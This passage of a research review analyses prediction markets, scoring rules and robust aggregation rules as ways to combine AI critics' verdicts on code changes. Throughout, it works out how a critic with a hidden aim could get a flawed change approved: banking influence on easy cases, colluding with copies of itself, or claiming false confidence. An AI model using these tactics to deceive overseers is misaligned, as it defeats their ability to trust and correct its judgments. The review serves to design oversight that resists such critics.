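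This was tested in simulations with two to four traders and limits from 0.01 to 0.50. With two traders and no effective limit, the manipulator was the last to reveal its signal half the time. With small enough limits, that share rose above 80% in most settings. In the best cases, the error in the early price was about a tenth of the error in the final price. The benefit shrank when honest traders also tended to have strong evidence, because they then looked more like the manipulator. Very small limits sometimes made things worse, because the manipulator could move the price before the honest trader's moves revealed anything.

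The method relies on the manipulator wanting the most extreme price possible, but the fifth critic only needs a price just under 0.65. With a limit of 0.06, it could move the price from 0.74 to 0.68 and then to 0.64, stopping short of the limit on the second trade as an honest critic might. Trade limits therefore look more useful when the outside interest keeps growing with the price than when the overseer applies a known threshold.

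### Manipulation as a subsidy to informed traders

Hanson and Oprea reach a much more optimistic conclusion with a different kind of market. They start from Albert Kyle's 1985 model of stock trading, in which an informed trader knows what the asset is worth and noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the asset's expected value given that total. Noise trading allows the informed trader to profit, because the market maker cannot tell whose orders carry information.

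Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the price and a target. The manipulator also cares about trading profit, but gives up some of it to bring the price closer to the target. The other traders know only the target's mean and variance.

The mean has no effect on prices. Suppose everyone expects the manipulator to lower the price by 0.10 on average. They interpret the orders with this in mind, so the resulting price is 0.10 higher than if they had taken the orders at face value, which cancels the expected push.

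The remaining, unpredictable part of the target acts as extra noise. In Kyle's original model, extra noise does not make the price less accurate, because the informed trader hides larger orders in it. The price removes half of the initial variance however much noise there is. But the informed trader's expected profit grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. In Hanson and Oprea's version, traders also choose how much effort to put into gathering information. A more unpredictable manipulator makes information more profitable, so traders gather more of it, and the price can become more accurate on average.

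An average can hide large errors in individual verdicts. If the other participants expect a downward push of 0.10 and the manipulator pushes by 0.16, the price ends up about 0.06 too low and a flawed change may pass. If the manipulator pushes by only 0.04, the price ends up about 0.06 too high and the system may block a sound change.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Traders are risk-neutral and respond to profit. Hanson and Oprea (2004), in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, an early draft, state the first of these explicitly, although the draft also allows for some irrational trading.
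- More effort produces more information. If the five critics have all read the same code and have no further tests to run, a larger profit cannot make them better informed.
- The other traders know how the manipulator's target is distributed. Huang and Shoham find it unsurprising that traders who know the mean target can cancel its average effect.
- The manipulator's trades are unrelated to the truth. A critic that wants to hide a flaw has most reason to push when there is a flaw to hide. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, generalise Kyle's model to allow such correlations. When uninformed demand moves against the asset's value, the price in a large market still combines the strategic traders' information but misses what that demand would reveal.
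- The market maker pools the orders before setting a price. Huang and Shoham note that the result does not apply to market scoring rules. In an LMSR, traders act one at a time, and the last of them can push the price without anyone adjusting for it.

### A trader whose interest everyone knows

*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, first published in 2011 and later extended) analyses an LMSR directly. Its motivating example is a market on how widespread flu will be. A public health agency orders vaccine according to the final price, and one trader is a company that sells vaccine.

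In the model, Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, with b = 1. Each has private evidence that is either favourable or unfavourable to the event. Alice also receives an outside payoff that rises with the final price, and Bob knows exactly how much it rises. Bob has no outside payoff and trades last, so he always moves the price to his own belief. Alice can raise the final price only by convincing him that her evidence is favourable.

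In one of the paper's numerical examples, Alice's honest estimate is 0.64 with favourable evidence and 0.54 with unfavourable evidence, and her outside payoff equals the final price. The final price is 0.1 higher if Bob believes her evidence is favourable than if he believes it is unfavourable. If Bob trusted a price of 0.64, an Alice with unfavourable evidence could set that price, losing 0.021 in the market but gaining 0.1 outside it. She would therefore bluff, so Bob cannot simply trust her.

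Alice can still convince Bob by paying more. With unfavourable evidence, the highest price she would set is about 0.747, where her market loss of 0.1 cancels the gain from deceiving Bob. With favourable evidence, a high price costs her less, so her limit rises to about 0.827. Alice therefore sets 0.747 when her evidence is favourable and honestly sets 0.54 when it is unfavourable. Bob can believe the higher price because bluffing at that price would gain her nothing. Chen, Gao and colleagues call this a *separating equilibrium*, since different evidence leads to different trades. The final price combines everything that Alice and Bob know, although the price between their trades is too high.

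Oddly, the suspicion in this equilibrium reduces the profit of the trader with good news. By setting 0.747 instead of 0.64, she loses about 0.028, which goes to Bob. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare the equilibrium with the economist Michael Spence's theory of education, in which a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able workers find it harder to get.

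A separating equilibrium of this kind exists if and only if Alice's limit is at least as high with favourable evidence as with unfavourable evidence. This is always true when her evidence and Bob's are independent, because she then gains the same amount from deceiving him in either case, while a high price costs her less when her evidence is favourable.

The condition can fail when the evidence is correlated. In another of the paper's examples, Alice's and Bob's evidence nearly always disagree, and the event is certain if both are favourable but very unlikely otherwise. If Alice's evidence is unfavourable, Bob's is probably favourable, so deceiving him would raise the final price from nearly 0 to 1. If hers is favourable, Bob's is probably unfavourable, and convincing him gains her almost nothing. In the extreme case, her limit is 0.63 with unfavourable evidence and zero with favourable evidence.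 An honest Alice is then not willing to set any price that a dishonest one would not also set. The evidence of AI critics that read the same code is also correlated, though it usually agrees, so the guarantee for independent evidence does not cover them.

Even when a separating equilibrium exists, the traders may not reach it. There can also be *pooling equilibria*, in which Alice sometimes or always makes the same trade on different evidence. In one of these, using the numbers from the flu model, she sets 0.64 whatever she knows, so Bob learns nothing from her trade and relies on his own evidence.

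Chen, Gao and colleagues give several reasons to expect separation instead. For example, Bob should not suspect a bluff at a price so high that a bluffer would certainly lose by setting it. They also show that separation maximises the traders' combined payoff if the outside payoff is a convex function of the final price, meaning that each further increase in the price is worth at least as much as the one before. This last argument does not apply to an approval threshold, because the fifth critic gains its whole outside payoff when the price crosses 0.65 and nothing from moving it further.

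### A trader whose interest is uncertain

Suppose now that Bob knows only that Alice has an outside interest with some probability. If Alice has no interest and her evidence is favourable, she sets her honest price of 0.64, since she has no reason to pay extra to convince Bob. If she has an interest and her evidence is unfavourable, she can bluff by setting the same price. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if the interest is large enough to make the bluff worthwhile, there is no equilibrium in which Bob can always tell these two cases apart, however small the probability that Alice has an interest.

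The proof does not quantify how much information the market loses, and the average loss can be small. In the flu example, Alice's evidence is unfavourable one time in ten. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that she has an outside interest. In one equilibrium, she sets the price at 0.54 only when her evidence is unfavourable and she has no outside interest, and at 0.64 otherwise. When Bob sees 0.64, he puts the chance of a bluff at about 1% and hardly adjusts for it. The final price is almost exactly right in most markets, but it is almost 0.1 too high when Alice is bluffing.

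Hanson and Oprea found that uncertainty about a manipulator can improve accuracy, while Chen, Gao and colleagues found that it prevents the market from combining all the information. The results are compatible because the models differ in what is uncertain and in what the manipulator knows. Hanson and Oprea's traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants, and its errors in either direction give them a reason to learn more about the asset. They lose little by treating its trades as noise, because those trades carry no information about the asset's value. In the flu model, Bob knows which direction Alice would push the price but is unsure whether she has a reason to. She also has evidence that he cannot get elsewhere, and he has no way to gather more, however profitable it would be. He can avoid being deceived by discounting her trades, but he then loses her evidence.

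The papers also use different standards. Hanson and Oprea measure average accuracy, whereas a separating equilibrium requires the final price to reflect every piece of evidence. A market with a rare manipulator could be accurate on average and still not meet that requirement.

### Traders who help decide the outcome

In all these models, a trader who distorts the price loses money because the truth eventually determines the payments. A trader who can influence the outcome may avoid this loss or even profit from the distortion. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) derive the prices at which this happens in a game of trading and voting, where the average of Alice's and Bob's votes settles the market.

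With an LMSR that starts at 0.50, the critical prices are 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose Alice moves the price to 0.8. Bob's best response is to move it to 1 and vote 1, and Alice also votes 1. If she had moved the price above 0.8, Bob would have done better to move it back to 0.5 and vote 0, making the average vote 0.5. So 0.8 is the highest price at which she can count on his cooperation, and they can cooperate without communicating. Together they take the most the operator can lose. With b = 100, Alice gets 47.0 units and Bob gets 22.3. In the longer version of the paper, Chakraborty and Das show that the quadratic and spherical scoring rules divide the profit even less equally.

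Collusion can be Alice's best plan even when Bob is unlikely to trade. He votes honestly if he does not trade, so she has to consider how likely he is to do so. In one example, she thinks there is a 52% chance that his private evidence points to 0, and collusion is her best plan if the chance that he trades is above 17%. When she is 82% sure which way his evidence points, a 4% chance is enough. Adding honest voters who do not trade makes the prices more informative, because Bob's own evidence then affects whether he colludes with her.

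Ordinary measures of market quality may not reveal manipulation. In the model of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, where a trader can push the asset price that settles a contract, the contract market has no spread between buying and selling prices and the asset market becomes more liquid, but a person who buys the contract for ordinary reasons still loses money.

### A critic with unknown aims and a granted budget

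An AI critic has only the money its designer gives it. In the LMSR experiment of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), every trader started with £1,000. The cost of a distortion deters such a critic only if its training or instructions have made it care about losing money. The overseer also does not know how much an approval is worth to the critic, which makes it hard to choose the liquidity parameter b or to pay the critic the right amount to cancel its outside interest.

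Hanson and Oprea's model looks like a poor fit for this situation. The other critics would need to know how the manipulator's aims are distributed, and nobody has a record of this for a newly trained model. Several copies of that model may also share an aim, in which case their attempts to move the signal add up instead of averaging out. The optimistic result becomes more plausible if critics can use their winnings to run more tests or reason for longer, because profit then helps them gather information.

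The theoretical model in which a trader's interest is known fits one common arrangement quite well, where the AI that wrote the code also sits on the panel. The overseer can tell the other critics about the conflict of interest and have the AI that wrote the code trade first. Under Huang and Shoham's assumptions, the other critics could then ignore its trades, though they would also lose anything useful it knew.

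The uncertain version of the flu model seems closest to the case of a critic that may or may not have a hidden aim. It has only a few trades and fixed private evidence, and the likely direction of a bias is fairly easy to guess. It predicts that the panel performs well on nearly all code changes and is distorted on the few where the hidden interest is present, which is uncomfortable for an overseer. If the critic is also indifferent to its score, as in Huang and Shoham's model, only its budget limits how far it can move the price.

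A tight budget restricts honest critics as well as the manipulator. With b = 100, a critic needs 13.0 units to push the price from 0.74 to 0.65, so a budget of 12 would prevent that move. But if the market opens at 0.50 and each critic trades once, four honest critics with 12 units each can raise the price only to 0.69. The manipulator can then lower it to 0.61 with its own 12 units. In this example, a manipulator that trades last and ignores its losses can bring the price below 0.65 whatever the budget, as long as every critic has the same one.

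## Combining rules that limit the damage any one critic can do

Scoring rules and markets deter a manipulator only if it cares about its score. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad, requires no assumptions about motives. It measures how far a given number of bad reports can move the result, whether they come from lies, software faults or wild guesses.

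### How many bad reports it takes

The usual starting point is the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In this model, a critic's report is competent with probability 1 − α, meaning that it may be noisy but centres on the truth, and can be anything with probability α. The *breakdown point* of a combining rule is the smallest share of reports that someone must corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far from its uncorrupted value.

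The mean has a breakdown point of 1/N, the lowest possible, because a single report can move it any distance. The *median*, the middle report when the reports are in order, breaks only if at least half the panel is corrupted, which means three critics out of five. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If it drops one from each end, two corrupted reports can break it.

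Here is how the three rules behave in the running example, and in a second case where the honest critics disagree:

| Reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth critic honest (0.74) | 0.742 | 0.737 | 0.74 |
| Fifth critic reports 0.02 | 0.598 | 0.723 | 0.72 |
| Fifth critic and the 0.70 critic both report 0.02 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.72 |
| Honest critics at 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9; fifth reports anything | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.80 |

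The fifth critic can move the median only between the second-lowest and third-lowest of the four honest reports, which are 0.72 and 0.75 in the running example. The manipulator therefore lowers the signal from 0.74 to 0.72, whether it reports 0.70 or 0.02, and the system still blocks the change. A zero recorded by mistake has the same effect.

This protection depends on the honest critics agreeing with each other. When they split, as in the last row, the fifth critic can place the median anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Under the mean, it can move the result by only a fifth of the scale, whatever the others report. With the threshold at 0.65, the change passes under the mean whatever the fifth critic reports, but under the median the fifth critic decides the verdict. A majority vote has the same weakness, because with an odd number of critics it gives the same verdict as comparing the median with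 the threshold. Honest critics probably split most often on hard cases, and a manipulator may well care about those. If most of the honest critics make the same mistake, the median will reproduce it.

### Why exaggeration doesn't pay under a median

A participant has *single-peaked* preferences if it has one favourite value for the result and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side. For such participants, the median is *strategy-proof*, meaning that none of them can get a better result by reporting anything other than its favourite value. This is a classical result in voting theory, which the economist Hervé Moulin generalised in 1980.

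Suppose the signal is the median of five critics' reports. One critic's target for the signal is 0.5, and the other four report 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80. If the first critic reports 0.5, the median is 0.72. Any lower report leaves the median at 0.72, and a high enough report moves it further from 0.5. The same argument works in the other direction when the median is below the critic's target.

The mean gives this critic a reason to exaggerate. Reporting 0.5 makes the mean 0.694, while reporting 0 lowers it to 0.594, which is closer to the critic's target. So even a critic that sincerely judges 0.5 to be the right answer sends the same report as a manipulator.

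Strategy-proofness makes a critic report the signal it would like to see, which matches its own estimate only if it wants the signal to be accurate by that estimate. A critic that wants the code approved can report 0 regardless of its estimate without violating the theorem. The theorem also covers only a single number, and it does not hold in general for the geometric median of several scores.

The median is more useful when combined with a proper scoring rule. Under the mean, the fifth critic would lie whenever approval was worth more to it than the score it gave up. Under the median, it can't get the change approved when the other four are at 0.70 or above, so lying would only lower its expected score. The incentive to lie returns when the critic thinks the others may split around the threshold.

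### The geometric median on panels of AI judges

Critics that grade text often give several scores at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness. Acharya and colleagues recommend combining the critics' scores with the *geometric median*, rather than taking the median of each attribute separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the critics' sets of scores. With only one attribute, it is the ordinary median. It has no general formula, so software starts from the mean, weights each critic by one divided by its distance from the current point, takes the weighted average, and repeats until the point stops moving, with critics far from the rest losing influence at each step.

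The method is meant for reports that look plausible on each attribute but not as a whole. For example, if the true scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, a corrupted report of 0 and 5 stays within the scale on both attributes but is a Euclidean distance of 3.54 from the true scores.

The breakdown point is the same as the median's, and there is also a bound on the error below that point. If a share 1 − α of the reports lie within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median lies within

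r·(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of it. The factor multiplying r is 1.03 with one corrupted critic in five and 1.34 with two in five, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. Adding critics does not reduce r, which measures how closely the competent critics agree with the truth. Acharya and colleagues also prove that no combining rule can remove the damage entirely. Corrupted reports can make two different truths produce the same distribution of scores, and some error then remains however large the panel is.

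Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median on scores from 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. Three benchmarks supplied reference scores: HelpSteer 2, where people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes; HelpSteer 3, which records people's preferences between pairs of responses; and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses. They formed four panels of three models each and randomly replaced individual scores at rates of up to 50%. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

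| What replaced the critic's scores | Result for the geometric median |
|---|---|
| Zeros, as after a software fault | Within 0.3 of the mean's error |
| The reference scores turned upside down | Within 0.3 of the mean's error |
| The lowest or highest score, at random for each attribute | About 19% less error than the mean in the main comparison |
| Heavy-tailed random numbers centred far above the scale | 10 to 1,000 times less error than the mean |
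| The reference scores plus ordinary noise | Slightly more error than the mean |

The 19% figure comes from a panel of three critics, with 38 billion parameters in total, tested on HelpSteer 2 with 30% of scores replaced. The geometric median of their scores had an error of 1.18, and the mean had an error of about 1.45. A single model with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by less than 1%.

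In the control with ordinary noise, each replacement score was the reference score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean was the most accurate rule, as theory predicts for errors that centre on the truth. All the rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, presumably because the replacements were closer to the reference scores than the critics' real scores were.

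These conditions differ from those on a panel with one persistent manipulator. When 30% of scores are replaced at random, 22% of items have at least two bad scores out of three, which is more than a median can withstand. One manipulator on a panel of three can only ever contribute one bad score per item. But a manipulator can target items on which the honest critics disagree, which random corruption does not do. A critic that always gives the lowest score would most resemble the zeros in the first row, where the choice of rule made little difference.

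### How much simple clipping would have done

Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean has "unbounded bias" under contamination. The bias is each critic's contamination rate times the distance between its typical corrupted report and the truth, averaged over the critics. A larger panel gives each critic a smaller share of the mean, but a corrupted report far enough from the truth can still shift the mean by any amount.

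The proof is correct if a report can be any number, but a probability can't exceed 1 and a benchmark score should stay on its scale. If the software clips reports, replacing any number outside the scale with the nearest endpoint, the bias of the mean cannot exceed α times the width of the scale. A single manipulator among five critics can then move the mean by at most a fifth of that width.

The largest gains in the experiment came from scores that clipping would have changed. Each heavy-tailed replacement was the reference score plus 10, plus a draw from a Cauchy distribution (which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean) multiplied by twice the range of the scores. HelpSteer 2 uses a scale from 0 to 4, and only about 5% to 8% of these replacements would fall within it. With 40% of scores replaced, the error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. The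 mean's error was roughly 540 times larger, but both results are useless on this scale. No clipped score can be wrong by more than 4, so clipping would have brought either rule's error below 9.2.

A simple calculation suggests that, once scores are clipped to the scale, the median keeps some advantage over the mean when few scores are corrupted but loses it when many are. The calculation uses one attribute with a true score of 2 and three critics that are perfect except when a clipped heavy-tailed number replaces their score. At a replacement rate of 10%, the mean has an error of 0.37 and the median 0.27. At 40%, the median does worse than the mean, with an error of 0.98 against 0.81, because at least two of the three scores are bad on 35% of items. The gains by factors of hundreds therefore mostly support checking that scores are on the scale. The 19% gain is better evidence for the geometric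 median itself, because those corrupted scores were already on the scale.

### Weighting critics by their record

An overseer that uses the same critics many times can give more weight to those that have done well. In the Weighted Majority algorithm, as Chen and Vaughan describe it, a critic with total losses L so far gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηL). The learning rate η sets how quickly losses reduce a critic's influence. LMSR prices have the same form, with outcomes in place of critics and 1/b in place of η.

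*Regret* is the amount by which the overseer's total loss exceeds that of the best single critic. With N critics and T items, and losses between 0 and 1, the regret of Weighted Majority is at most

ηT + ln(N)/η.

For five critics and 1,000 code changes, the best η is about 0.04 and the bound is about 80, or 0.08 per change. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the losses. Unlike the median, the algorithm doesn't need an honest majority, because one good critic is enough to keep the total loss low.

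But the bound covers only the total, and the overseer may care about one change far more than the other 999. A critic can gain weight on easy cases and use it on that one. Suppose that over 500 easy changes the fifth critic's loss averages 0.05 and each of the others averages 0.10. With η at 0.04, its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.41. On the change it wants approved, any report below 0.51 now brings the weighted mean under 0.65. With equal weights, it would have had to report below 0.28. If an audit later finds the flaw, reporting 0.51 instead of 0.74 adds 0.17 to its loss, which reduces its weight by less than 1%.

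A weighted median would help here. It orders the reports and takes the one at which the accumulated weight reaches half the total. In this example the median cannot fall below 0.70, so the system blocks the change. But if one critic holds more than half the weight, its report becomes the signal, so the overseer would also need to cap the weights.

A combining rule should weight critics by their results, not by what they say about themselves. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of agents that exchange answers and weight them by stated confidence. One adversarial agent in seven ruined the results by always claiming full confidence.

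A manipulator can also keep doing harm while retaining enough influence to affect the result. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a system with one honest expert, who is right with probability μ, and one malicious expert, who always knows the true answer and chooses its own answers to maximise the system's loss. After each wrong answer, the system multiplies the expert's weight by a fixed number ε below 1. If the malicious expert must plan all its answers in advance, always lying is close to the best plan over a long period. Its weight soon becomes negligible, so the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as with the honest expert alone.

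A malicious expert that can react to events does more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, describe a simple strategy. The malicious expert lies, and loses weight if the honest expert was right. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its weight, and then it lies again. If the honest expert is right 90% of the time (μ = 0.9), ε is one half and the weights start out equal, this strategy raises the average loss from 0.10 to 0.115. No strategy can raise it above 1 − μ², or 0.19, in the long run.

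This is consistent with the regret bound, which guarantees a small average regret only if η shrinks as the number of items grows, whereas here the penalty for a mistake stays fixed. Bayraktar and colleagues show that an adaptive version of the algorithm is asymptotically optimal for the overseer. The adaptive version handles a steady stream of lies about equally important items, but it offers no special protection for the most important item.

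### A limit on total damage

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises a different approach, the *influence limiter*, which they introduced in 2007. They designed it for websites that recommend films, books or articles, where sellers may create fake accounts to promote their own items.

The system takes ratings in sequence and records how much each one changes its prediction of whether a given user will like an item. When that user later rates the item, the system raises the credit of raters that improved the prediction and lowers the credit of those that made it worse. Before accepting a new rating, the system scales down its effect so that the greatest possible harm is no more than the rater's credit. Each rater starts with a credit of c/n, so it can do at most c/n net damage over all items, and an attacker with n fake accounts can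 do at most c. This limit holds no matter how many raters are honest. A rater that wants as much influence as possible does best to rate honestly.

In the running example, suppose the overseer measures error by the Brier loss and gives each critic a starting credit of 0.01. The panel's estimate is 0.74 when the fifth critic reports. If the code is flawed, lowering the estimate to 0.65 would add 0.055 to the loss, which is more than a new critic's credit. The limiter would let the critic lower it only to about 0.72.

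The critic can easily earn the rest. Starting from a credit of 0.01, it can move an estimate of 0.50 by only about 0.01 in the right direction, but this nearly doubles its credit. After three such corrections on easy changes, it has about 0.075 and can push the estimate for the important change below the threshold. The bound still holds, because the limiter measures prediction error, and by that measure the critic's earlier help outweighs the harm. But the overseer may lose far more from approving one badly flawed change than it gains from three slightly better estimates. Multiplying each item's credits and debits by that item's stakes would reduce this problem, provided the overseer knows in advance which changes matter most.

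Influence limits also waste information, because honest newcomers must earn their influence too. Resnick and Sami prove that the information discarded from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any system with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case. With c at 0.05, preparing for 1,000 fake accounts (n) instead of five roughly doubles log(n/c). No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts. An overseer of AI critics has an advantage over a public website because it decides which models join the panel, but it should count copies of one model as possible accomplices.

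The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so it misses the harm from a report that misleads later participants. And it works only if it eventually becomes clear who was right. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, simulated a system that uses evidence to settle disputes over criticism, but few disputes were settled because the evidence was seldom available. The system's defences against fake identities and collusion rings worked beyond low attack intensities, but they also made an honest account's rank a poorer guide to the quality of its work.

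*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a reputation protocol under which honest users do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones, even when a large majority of users are dishonest and coordinate their attacks. The protocol works by tracking trust and obligations between individual users, but a panel with a single overseer and a handful of critics has no such network of relationships.

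### Critics that want influence

When critics are weighted by past accuracy, a critic may report dishonestly to gain weight. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, which combined election polls and published ratings of the pollsters. In the paper's model, the overseer multiplies a critic's weight after each item by a factor that depends on its report and the outcome, and the critic reports whatever maximizes its expected weight. Honest reporting is then the best strategy if and only if that factor is a proper scoring rule.

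A critic minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting its true belief, but this is not true of the absolute loss, which is the absolute difference between report and outcome. Under the absolute loss, a critic that believes 0.49 does best to report 0. If a second critic believes 1 and reports it, the reports average 0.5, although the beliefs average 0.745. With such misreporting, the worst-case loss of the standard yes-or-no algorithm is four times that of the best critic, compared with twice when critics are honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduce the factor of four to 3.41 with a different scoring rule. They also show that under the absolute loss no natural algorithm can make average regret vanish when critics are selfish.

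Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that proper scoring gives groups, as well as individuals, an incentive to report honestly. This is compatible with Chun and Shachter's proof that colluders can always gain under such rules, because the two results measure a group's gain differently. Roughgarden and Schrijvers calculate each critic's expected weight according to that critic's own belief, then add these up. By that measure, two critics that put the probability of an event at 0.6 and 0.8 lose by both reporting 0.7. But their combined Brier loss is 0.02 lower whether or not the event happens, so if they start with equal weights, their combined weight ends up higher. Copies of one model that aimed to increase their joint influence could therefore still gain by colluding.

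Critics probably care more about their share of the total weight than its absolute size, since doubling everyone's weight changes nothing. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that standard algorithms then reward misreporting even with the Brier loss. Suppose one critic believes 0.5 and the other four report 0. If the answer is yes, the other four all lose weight, so each unit of weight the first critic keeps is a larger share of the total. It therefore does best to report more than 0.5, or about 0.58 with a high learning rate of 0.5. This raises its expected share only slightly, from 24.19% to 24.26%.

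Their remedy, called Weighted-Score Update, multiplies each critic's share by

1 − η·(its loss − the weighted average loss of the panel).

The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, and a critic's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so under a proper loss a critic does best by reporting honestly. The regret is at most 2√(T ln N), the same as the Weighted Majority bound with the best η. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest on 267 American football games. Its regret was almost identical to that of a standard multiplicative algorithm, but Hedge, which is better suited to the Brier loss, did better than both. Because the forecasts were already on record, the comparison measured the safeguard's effect on regret but could not test whether it changes how anyone reports.

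Weighted-Score Update guarantees honesty only for critics that look one item ahead. For critics that look further, Freeman and colleagues adapted the lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues, but could not prove that the regret vanishes. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) shows that a standard algorithm keeps these critics' reports within about 1/√T of their beliefs, where T is the number of items. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, 2025) gave the first method that is exactly truthful for such critics and has vanishing average regret. Its total regret grows with √(TN), where N is the number of critics, so it is higher for larger panels.

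All of this work assumes that experts ultimately want influence itself. A critic with an outside interest wants to use that influence for something else. Honest reporting gains influence fastest under these rules, so the critic has every reason to report honestly until the change it cares about comes up. The only penalty for dishonesty at that point is a loss of future influence, which may no longer be worth anything to the critic.

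## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

The models of manipulation assume that traders reason correctly from what they know. Economists have tested this by setting up small markets, usually among students, in which a few traders have a reason to distort the price.

In a real market, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulator. In a laboratory market, the experimenter draws the true value of a share, gives the traders private clues about it and decides what each can earn. The experimenter can then work out the price that would reflect every clue and compare it with the price the traders reach.

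A common design uses a share that pays 100 if an event called Black happens and nothing if it doesn't. Both outcomes start out equally likely, and each trader gets a clue that is right two times out of three. Each clue for Black doubles the odds of Black, and each clue against it halves them. If six of eight clues point to Black, the odds are 2⁶/2² = 16 to 1, so the price should be 94. If only three do, it should be 20. Black still happens in a fifth of those cases, and when it does, the experimenter can tell that the low price came from an unlucky set of clues, not manipulation.

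Most of these experiments use a *continuous double auction*, in which traders post offers to buy (bids) or sell (asks), and a trade happens when someone accepts an offer. Unlike an LMSR, it has no automated market maker, so a manipulator can trade only with other participants.

### Markets that withstood manipulation

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, paid half of their traders a bonus that rose with the median price. They built on a design by Plott and Sunder in which a share has one of three values and each trader is told one value the share does not have, so the traders together know the true value. The manipulators bid more, but prices were no less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, say that the other traders knew which way the manipulators were pushing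 and allowed for it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* still cites the experiment in 2026 as evidence that manipulation does not reduce accuracy.

However, Hanson, Oprea and Porter themselves pointed out that each manipulator had a reason to let the others raise the price. All of them gained from a higher median price, but whoever overpaid for a share bore that loss alone. The prices may also have been inaccurate even without manipulation. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists this experiment among several that found substantial mispricing in markets with a single kind of share, whereas Deck and colleagues count the experiment's markets without manipulators as a success. If the prices were already inaccurate, the manipulators had less accuracy to reduce.

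An overseer cares less about the price than about what someone would conclude from it. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) therefore added observers in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* These observers had no clues of their own, could not trade, and earned a fixed sum if they correctly predicted whether the share was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators all had the same target value, which was unrelated to the true value. In addition to any trading profit, each manipulator earned a bonus that rose with the percentage of observers who predicted the target.

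Prices only partly reflected the clues, but they still helped the observers predict better than by guessing. The manipulators tried to move the price, and Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that this made the observers less accurate. However, yes-or-no predictions are a coarse measure because, as Deck and colleagues note, they don't distinguish an observer who thinks Black has a 51% chance from one who is 99% sure.

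### A robot that buys early and sells late

Veiga and Vorsatz (2009), in *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market*, used a computer program as the manipulator. Twelve people traded a share with either a high or a low value, and only three of them knew which. The program, which had no information about the value, bought ten shares at the start of each period and sold them later. When the value was low, the last price of the period was significantly higher with the program than without it. Some uninformed traders took the early purchases as a sign that someone knew the value was high, and drove the price up further. The program lost money on average.

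The follow-up experiment, *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (a 2008 working paper, published in 2010), involved 432 students in 36 sessions. The share was now worth 125, 375 or 525. In some sessions, four of the twelve traders knew its exact value. In others, six or all twelve knew only one of the two values it did not have. The traders knew that an uninformed robot was present but not how it traded.

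The robot clearly affected prices only when the share was worth 125 and four traders knew this. In that case, the average price over the period was 303 with the robot and 234 without it. The last price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot stopped trading at least 50 seconds before the end of each five-minute period, so the others had time to correct the price. When the insiders had only partial information, the other traders apparently did not take the early purchases as a sign of inside knowledge.

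The robot was also a smaller part of the market in the follow-up. Traders in the first experiment started with two shares each, so the robot's ten shares were equal to over 40% of their total holdings. In the follow-up they started with four each, which reduced that figure to about 21%. Veiga and Vorsatz say the last price held up better because of this and the extra informed trader.

Even without the robot, a share worth 125 ended at 213. Traders could not sell shares they did not own, so an insider who knew the price was far too high could sell only four shares. A market in which critics can bet in only one direction, or run out of funds quickly, would have the same weakness.

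### Bluffing in scoring-rule markets

The robot's trading pattern resembles the bluffs in Chen and colleagues' theory of market scoring rules. Jian and Sami (2012) tested that theory in the laboratory in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They compared markets where participants traded in a fixed order with the more usual kind, where anyone may trade at any time. They also varied whether the participants' clues were complementary, meaning that each clue was worth more to someone who knew the others, as in the example of the two code modules.

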